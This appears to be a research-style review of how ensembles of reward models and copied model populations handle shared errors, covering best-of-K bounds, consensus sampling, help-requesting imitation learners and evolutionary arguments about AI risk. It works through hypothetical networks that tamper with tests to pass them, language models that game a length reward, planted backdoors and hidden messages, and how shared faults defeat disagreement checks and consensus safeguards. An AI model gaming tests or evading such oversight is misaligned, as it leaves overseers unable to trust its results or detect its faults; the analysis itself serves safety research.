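Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether free-text answers were right or wrong. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

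Both 2025 studies measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures are not estimates of ρ for reward models that score long answers. They do show that using models from different companies is not enough to make errors independent.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Disagreement between judges looks like a natural warning sign, but Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August 2026 preprint, prove that it cannot detect an error common to all of them. Write each member's error as c + u_j, where c is shared and u_j belongs to member j alone. If these parts are independent, then

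variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the variance of the members' rewards for one answer, as in the variance-penalised rule. The shared error c appears only in the first formula, so members can disagree widely even when their average is accurate, and their average can be badly wrong even when they agree closely.

No statistic computed from the rewards alone can identify an error that all the reward models share. Suppose four reward models all give an answer in list format 0.9 and an ordinary answer 0.6. The list may really be better by 0.3, or the answers may be equally good and all four models may overrate lists by 0.3. The rewards are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an exact check of the answer or a careful human judgement, or an assumption about how the errors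 arise.

The squared-error identity has the same limitation, because the members' variance measures how much error averaging has removed, not how much remains.

### Choosing the best of K answers

A small error shared by the reward models may do little harm if they only score a single answer from a language model. It matters more when a program keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, because a larger K makes it more likely that at least one answer has a large error in its favour.

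If v is the variance of the averaged error, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance, Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen answer's reward exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log K).

This leaves out errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally, since they don't change which answer is chosen. The chosen answer's quality is below the best available answer's by at most twice the same amount, again on average.

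Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1. With one member and 32 answers, the limit is 2.63. With five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 and the limit falls to 2.04, but increasing the number of answers to about 320 raises it back to 2.63. At the same correlation, 1,024 answers would raise it to 2.63 even with an unlimited number of members. If the five members' errors were independent, it would take about 34 million answers. So when errors are correlated, a modest amount of extra search cancels the ensemble's protection.

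Afrin and Shihab first checked the mathematics with simulated bell-curve errors in 120 settings. The average results stayed within the limits in every setting, but the simulations do not show that real judges' errors have the assumed form.

They then tested real reward models from three families on answers from two small language models. A panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5. With 32 answers per prompt, using four judges instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

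These figures use another reward model as the measure of true quality. That model's errors enter the estimated error of every judge in the panel, so they look like errors the judges share. The panel's true effective size could therefore be higher than 1.5. The choice of reward model matters a great deal, because two candidates for this role had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

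A test on school mathematics avoided this problem because a program could check the answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The full panel chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the five scores was clearly better than the plain mean at finding correct answers.

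This is fairly weak evidence about current systems. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and the test covered one kind of task. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve, but it was too loose to be informative with the 80 problems set aside for it. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

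Their limits also don't automatically apply to reinforcement learning, where each new answer can depend on earlier rewards. The limits hold there only if the judges' errors stay as small and as centred as before. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that this condition often fails, since training produced more and more answers of a kind that the reward model scored inaccurately.

### Selection among answers

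Optimization selects the language model's answers, but nothing selects among the reward models in any of these ensembles. The reward models' weights and their shares of the average stay fixed while the language model trains.

The standard form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward R minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. (This λ is not the one in the variance penalty.) The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. This is the replicator equation, with answers as the types and exp(R/λ) as their fitness.

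Suppose 8% of a language model's answers are lists, lists are no better than other answers, and λ is 0.1. If all five reward models overrate lists by 0.25, so does their average, and the share of lists rises to about 51%, the same as with any one of the models alone. If one of the five overrates lists by 0.25 and the others rate them correctly, the average overrates them by 0.05, and their share rises to about 13%.

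Training reward models separately does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Different random initializations can make some errors differ, but the models still learn from the same preference data and often start from the same pretrained model. They can therefore all overrate lists even though none is a copy of another.

Copying would add to the correlation, because a copy starts with the same errors as its parent. If five members have independent errors and one overwrites another, the effective size falls from 5 to 3.57. If their errors already have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only from 1.67 to 1.56. Avoiding copying therefore preserves much less of the effective size when the members' errors are already strongly correlated.

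## How one faulty member fares with and without copying

If one member of an equal-weight ensemble has a dangerous fault, that member keeps the same small share of the average however well it scores. In a population that copies its best members, the fault can spread to every member or die out. Once every member has the fault, their outputs no longer differ because of it, so a check for disagreement misses it.

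Copying might therefore affect safety by adding pressure toward whatever the evaluation rewards, spreading rare faults, and removing a warning sign. A hypothetical population of 20 networks helps show when each effect would occur.

### One tampering member in twenty

Suppose the networks have learned to repair computer programs, and engineers score them by how many tests the repaired programs pass. One network has learned to alter the tests instead, and always does so when given a hard bug. On the same bug, each of the other 19 alters the tests with probability 0.01 and otherwise tries to repair the program.

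In an equal-weight ensemble, the average probability of tampering is

(1 + 19 × 0.01)/20 = 0.0595.

If a program draws each action at random from these averaged probabilities, it tampers on about 6% of hard bugs, six times as often as an honest member would. If it always takes the most probable action, it never tampers. The faulty member's share stays at 5% in both cases, even if that member passes every test.

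Disagreement among the members also reveals the fault. The standard deviation of the 20 tampering probabilities is 0.22, and it would be zero without the faulty member.

### When tampering earns the highest score

Now suppose the engineers use population based training. In each round, the four lowest-scoring members each copy one of the four highest-scoring, chosen at random. Assume that the tampering member and its copies always score highest, and that further training doesn't change their behaviour.

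At first, one of the top four members tampers. Each of the four new copies has a one-in-four chance of coming from it, so it gains one copy on average. With two tampering members in the top group, they gain two copies on average. Once there are four tampering members, they fill the top group and gain four copies every round.

| Round | Tampering members | Average probability of tampering | Standard deviation |
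|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 6% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 21% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 8 | 41% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 12 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 16 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 20 | 100% | 0 |

The table shows expected numbers, and a real population would vary. There is a 32% chance that no other member copies the tampering member in the first round. But nothing overwrites a top-scoring member, so chance can only delay the takeover, which takes 6.6 rounds on average when such delays are included.

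Disagreement among the members rises before it disappears. Engineers who compared the members after round 3 would find a wide split and could investigate, but if they looked only at the finished population, they would find 20 networks in complete agreement.

The takeover depends on tampering scoring higher than honest work. If the honest members also pass every test, the faulty one ties with them. If the evaluation detects tampering and gives it a score of zero, copying removes the faulty member in the first round, whereas an equal-weight ensemble keeps it. Copying therefore favors whatever the evaluation rewards, which can be an advantage when the evaluation is good.

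### When the fault has no effect on the score

Many faults might never come up in an evaluation. If a network misbehaves only in a situation that the tests don't include, the fault doesn't affect its chances of being a parent.

Copying can still spread such a fault to every member, because all members eventually descend from a single ancestor in the initial population. If the fault is unrelated to the score, each of the 20 initial members is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the faulty one has a 1/20 chance of passing its fault to everyone and a 19/20 chance of eventually having no descendants.

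The average risk is the same as in the ensemble. With the earlier probabilities, it is

1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

But copying concentrates the risk in fewer systems. Suppose 20 companies each start with a population like this one. If they all use equal averaging, all 20 systems misbehave 6% of the time when the situation arises. If they all copy until every member of a system descends from one ancestor, then on average one company's system always misbehaves and the other 19 misbehave 1% of the time. Copying is worse if a system acts only on a majority vote, because the faulty member can't win the vote alone but always wins once its copies have replaced the other 19 members. Copying may be better if even occasional misbehaviour is disastrous, since most of the systems would have lost the fault.

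Larger populations don't reduce the long-run rate at which new faults of this sort take over. Suppose each member has a one-in-1,000 chance of acquiring such a fault in each round. A population of 20 then acquires one about every 50 rounds, and each fault has a one-in-20 chance of spreading to everyone, so one takes over about every 1,000 rounds. A population of 200 acquires ten times as many faults, but each is a tenth as likely to spread to everyone, so the rate is the same.

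### Asking for help when models disagree

Disagreement among models protects people only if the system responds to it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that acts on its own only to the extent that its models agree. The learner imitates a *demonstrator*, such as a human expert, and starts with many models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Each time the demonstrator acts, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update each model's share of the total probability.

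The learner considers only the most probable models. It goes through the models from largest share to smallest and includes each one whose share is at least α times the combined share of that model and those before it. With a smaller α, the learner includes more models.

For each action, the learner then uses the lowest probability that any included model gives it. Suppose three models give one action probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and give the only alternative 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

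In the 20-member example, this rule would limit tampering to 1%. But the faulty network gives an honest repair a probability of zero, so the rule would too, and the learner would ask for help the other 99% of the time. One honest repair by the demonstrator would end this, because Bayes' rule would then reduce the faulty network's share to zero.

A fault that appears only in a rare situation is harder to remove in advance, since the faulty network may predict the demonstrator perfectly until then. The rule still helps if an honest model is among those included, because the models' predictions differ when the situation arises and the learner then asks the demonstrator.

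Cohen and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models and starts with share w, that policy stays among the included models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, the probability is at least 99%. They also prove that if a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the learner in charge. However, the upper bound on its probability rises over time, and falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer for the demonstrator.

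Requests for help also become rarer, but the proof still allows an enormous number of them. It bounds the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking, and with two actions and the values of w and α above, that bound is about 5 × 10^19.

A simulation of a travel agency with about half a million models went much better. Over 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and none of the three fussy clients left in any of 20 runs. Clients made requests on about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

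The weakest assumption is that one of the models exactly matches the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues accept is unrealistic in many settings. Engineers must also choose α without knowing w. If copying leaves only 20 copies of the faulty network, the lowest probability that any model gives to tampering is 1, so the learner tampers without ever asking.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use agreement to guard against dangers that nobody can find by inspecting an output. Examples are an image with a hidden message and a long program with a planted vulnerability. Their method doesn't need a definition of an unsafe output, and engineers don't need to know which models are safe. They do need to assume that at least s of their k models are. A program then follows these steps:

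1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that every model gives to this output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
3. If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to R attempts in total. If it accepts nothing, it gives no answer.

An output that only one model finds likely rarely passes the second step. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With a plain average, however, a single bad model can raise the risk by up to 1/k.

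The following table applies the rule to the 20 networks at each stage of the takeover, with s = 11 and one attempt.

| Tampering members | Program tampers | Program attempts an honest repair | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 4 | 1% | 63% | 36% |
| 8 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 12 | 28% | 0% | 72% |
| 16 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As long as at least 11 members are honest, the program tampers no more often than an honest member would, but it refuses increasingly often. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals but increases the risk of tampering. With eight tampering members, ten attempts would cut refusals from 72% to 4% and raise tampering from 1% to 3.4%.

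Once most members tamper, the assumption behind s = 11 is false and the protection fails. At the end of the takeover, the program always answers and always tampers. A low refusal rate can therefore mean either that nearly all members are honest or that nearly all have the same fault.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling with three sources of images. Two were the same ordinary image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned such an image, and it refused 37% of the time with one attempt and never with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

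This was an easy test. The dishonest source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it conspicuous, and the two honest sources agreed perfectly because they were the same model. Separately trained models can write equally good answers in different words, so each may give the other's exact wording almost no probability. Kalai and colleagues call the shared probability *overlap*:

overlap = Σ_y min_i p_i(y),

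where p_i(y) is the probability that honest model i gives to output y. For long texts it may shrink exponentially with length, and then the program nearly always refuses. The method is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

Copying would prevent most refusals by greatly increasing overlap, but it would remove the protection. The rule works best with members that give similar answers when they function properly but fail in different ways.

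Separate training makes a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers, harder to exploit. With k = 20 and s = 11, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least ten models. In a copied population, one backdoored model could be enough if its descendants take over. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many separately trained models. Consensus sampling protects less against these because the models share an error.

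*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a follow-up from December 2025, says the method controls risk only partially. The paper proposes a version that tracks failed attempts and is meant to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a particular task. Even this version would presumably struggle if every model had the same fault.

### An evolutionary method that exploited the reward less

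One experiment seems to count against the idea that selection by score encourages cheating. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared an *evolution strategy* with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and uses gradients to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The evolution strategy doesn't use gradients. In each round it makes N copies of a network (30 in their tests), adds random noise ε_n to the weights of each, and scores them. It then converts each score to Z_n, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the mean, and updates the original weights:

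θ ← θ + η (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n.

Qiu and colleagues used both methods to make a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. When the prompt asked for a primary colour, for example, three meaningless symbols would have earned the same reward as "Red".

GRPO sometimes learned to produce meaningless symbols when the penalty for moving away from the original model was small or absent. The evolution strategy never did this, even though it had no penalty. The table gives averages over four runs for each setting. Divergence measures how far the model's answers moved from the original model's.

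| Method | Penalty | Reward | Divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

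The averages leave out models that hacked the reward, which may be why GRPO seems to diverge least without a penalty. The evolution strategy's rewards were similar or higher, so weaker learning doesn't explain its better behaviour. It also raised the same model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best reinforcement learning method.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the noise makes some exploits unattractive because the evolution strategy favours weights whose neighbours also score well. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 in 10% of the noisy copies and zero in the rest. It averages 0.1 and loses to an honest solution that reliably earns 0.8. But an exploit that survives in 95% of the copies averages 0.95 and wins. If this explanation is right, the method protects only against fragile exploits. Qiu and colleagues say their account of why the methods differ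 still lacks direct evidence, and they tested reward hacking on only one model with one simple reward.

Despite its name, the evolution strategy isn't much like copying successful members. It merges all its noisy copies into one parent and then discards them. Suppose a network has one weight, and two copies have noise of +1 and −1. If the first scores 3 and the second scores 1, their Z values are +1 and −1, and the update is

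η × ½ × [(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1)] = η.

The update moves the parent away from the worse copy, which therefore contributes as much as the better one. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses the same update in another comparison with GRPO.

Every copy in the next round starts from the same merged weights, so there are no competing lines of descent. A fault in one copy can shift the parent slightly, but it can't spread from member to member as in the 20-member example. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general claim that evolutionary methods hack rewards more, but weak evidence about copying. A more direct test would train two populations on the same length reward, copy members in only one, and count how many members in each learned to produce symbols.

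### The dispute over evolutionary arguments about AI

Hendrycks applies natural selection to a much larger population, the AI systems that companies and governments use. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught breaking it. Hendrycks expects the agents with looser instructions to perform better on the whole because they have more options, and he expects competition to spread them. Careful developers could not prevent this on their own if less careful rivals could outcompete them.

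Hendrycks also points out that a system can spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't. The tampering network is a small example, because its repairs look successful to anyone who only counts passed tests.

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends to. An AI that takes over a person's job can count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks' argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This definition is so broad that selection almost automatically favours selfish systems. It is harder to establish whether the traits that spread would be dangerous, and that depends on what customers, regulators and safety tests reward.

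*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises a different evolutionary argument. The *sharp left turn* is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect it often compare it with human history. Evolution changed our ancestors slowly, but human abilities then grew very fast, and human values came to differ greatly from the reproductive success that evolution had selected for.

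Pope attributes the sudden growth to a peculiarity of evolution. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Culture let humans keep some of this learning. Pope estimates that even if only 1/10,000 of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI developers use most of their computation to train one large network directly, rather than training a huge number of small ones, deleting each one and passing on only a slightly improved design. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump from AI training.

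Pope makes a similar objection to the comparison between human values and reproductive success. The brains of people today learned in the modern world, not in the Stone Age, so their behaviour is the result of a new training run. It doesn't show what happens when a trained network meets unfamiliar inputs.

Critics replied that Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution has no place in forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls that conclusion "quite a leap" and notes that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope also slightly oversimplifies the bottleneck, since some other animals teach their young.

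Pope argues persuasively that a past outcome is poor evidence when its cause is absent. This doesn't refute Hendrycks, who argues that the conditions for selection are present in the AI industry. Both could be right, since evolution could be a bad guide to what happens inside one training run but a reasonable guide to which finished systems spread.

By Pope's standard, Neural Ensemble Search resembles evolution more closely than population based training does, because its networks pass on only their designs, not what they have learned. An equal-weight ensemble has no outer selection process.

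Pope later commented that *white-box* optimization, which uses a system's internal details, controls that system better than *black-box* optimization, which doesn't. Gradient descent is white-box, whereas natural selection and copying by score are black-box. This gives some reason to be wary of copying. But the evolution strategy is also black-box, and it exploited the length reward less than a gradient method did, so the rule probably has exceptions.

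### What separate training leaves open

We cannot infer from the absence of copying what goals gradient training gives each member. If the training reward favours tampering, every network's gradients can push it toward tampering, and engineers could end up with 20 faulty networks that never exchanged weights.

The protection that separate training offers depends on how often a single run produces the fault. If each of 20 runs independently has a 5% chance of producing a tampering network, the chance that most of the networks tamper is about one in two billion. If the engineers instead copied networks until all 20 descended from one ancestor, and tampering didn't affect the score, the chance that all 20 would tamper would be 5%. But if each run has a 90% chance of producing the fault, most of the networks are very likely to tamper with or without copying. In practice, the runs are unlikely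 to be independent, because they share training data and a reward.

In an answer to CuriousApe11's forum question, Steven Byrnes notes that a network trained on a reward need not have the goal of maximising it, or even represent what the reward is. Evolution is one example, but Byrnes thinks the point holds without it. Separately trained ensemble members could behave identically on every test for different reasons, and their average predictions on familiar inputs would not reveal the difference.

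In another answer to the same question, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution may become a better analogy if future networks do much of their learning after training. Training would then shape how a system learns, as evolution shapes brains, and would have less direct control over what it learns. An ensemble of such systems would still have no selection between members, but each member might later learn something its training never rewarded.

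### How developers can bring selection back

An ensemble that avoids selection during training can still undergo it afterwards. Suppose a developer trains the 20 program-repairing networks separately, releases the one that passes the most tests, and discards the rest. This is culling, and the tampering network is the one kept. If the developer then starts the next 20 networks from its weights, it becomes a parent with 20 offspring. The fault goes from 5% of the population to 100% in one generation, whereas population based training needed about six rounds.

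A fault can also be passed on without copying weights, since developers may use a successful model to write or choose training data for its successors. Pope considers this riskier than having AIs help design new architectures and training methods, because a model's values depend more on its data than on those choices. If each model refines the data for the next, the models could gradually move away from human values, although Pope expects the risk to be manageable. Passing on traits through training data is an example of what Hendrycks calls retention.

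Selection by developers can also make a population safer. Suppose 5% of training runs produce a tampering network, and a separate safety test catches 90% of those without ever failing an honest one. If the developer discards every network that fails and keeps one that passes, the chance that it tampers is

(0.05 × 0.1)/(0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%.

The test has made the fault about ten times rarer, but it can't detect any tampering network that remains. If the developer copies such a network into all 20 places, neither repeating the test nor comparing the members will reveal the fault.
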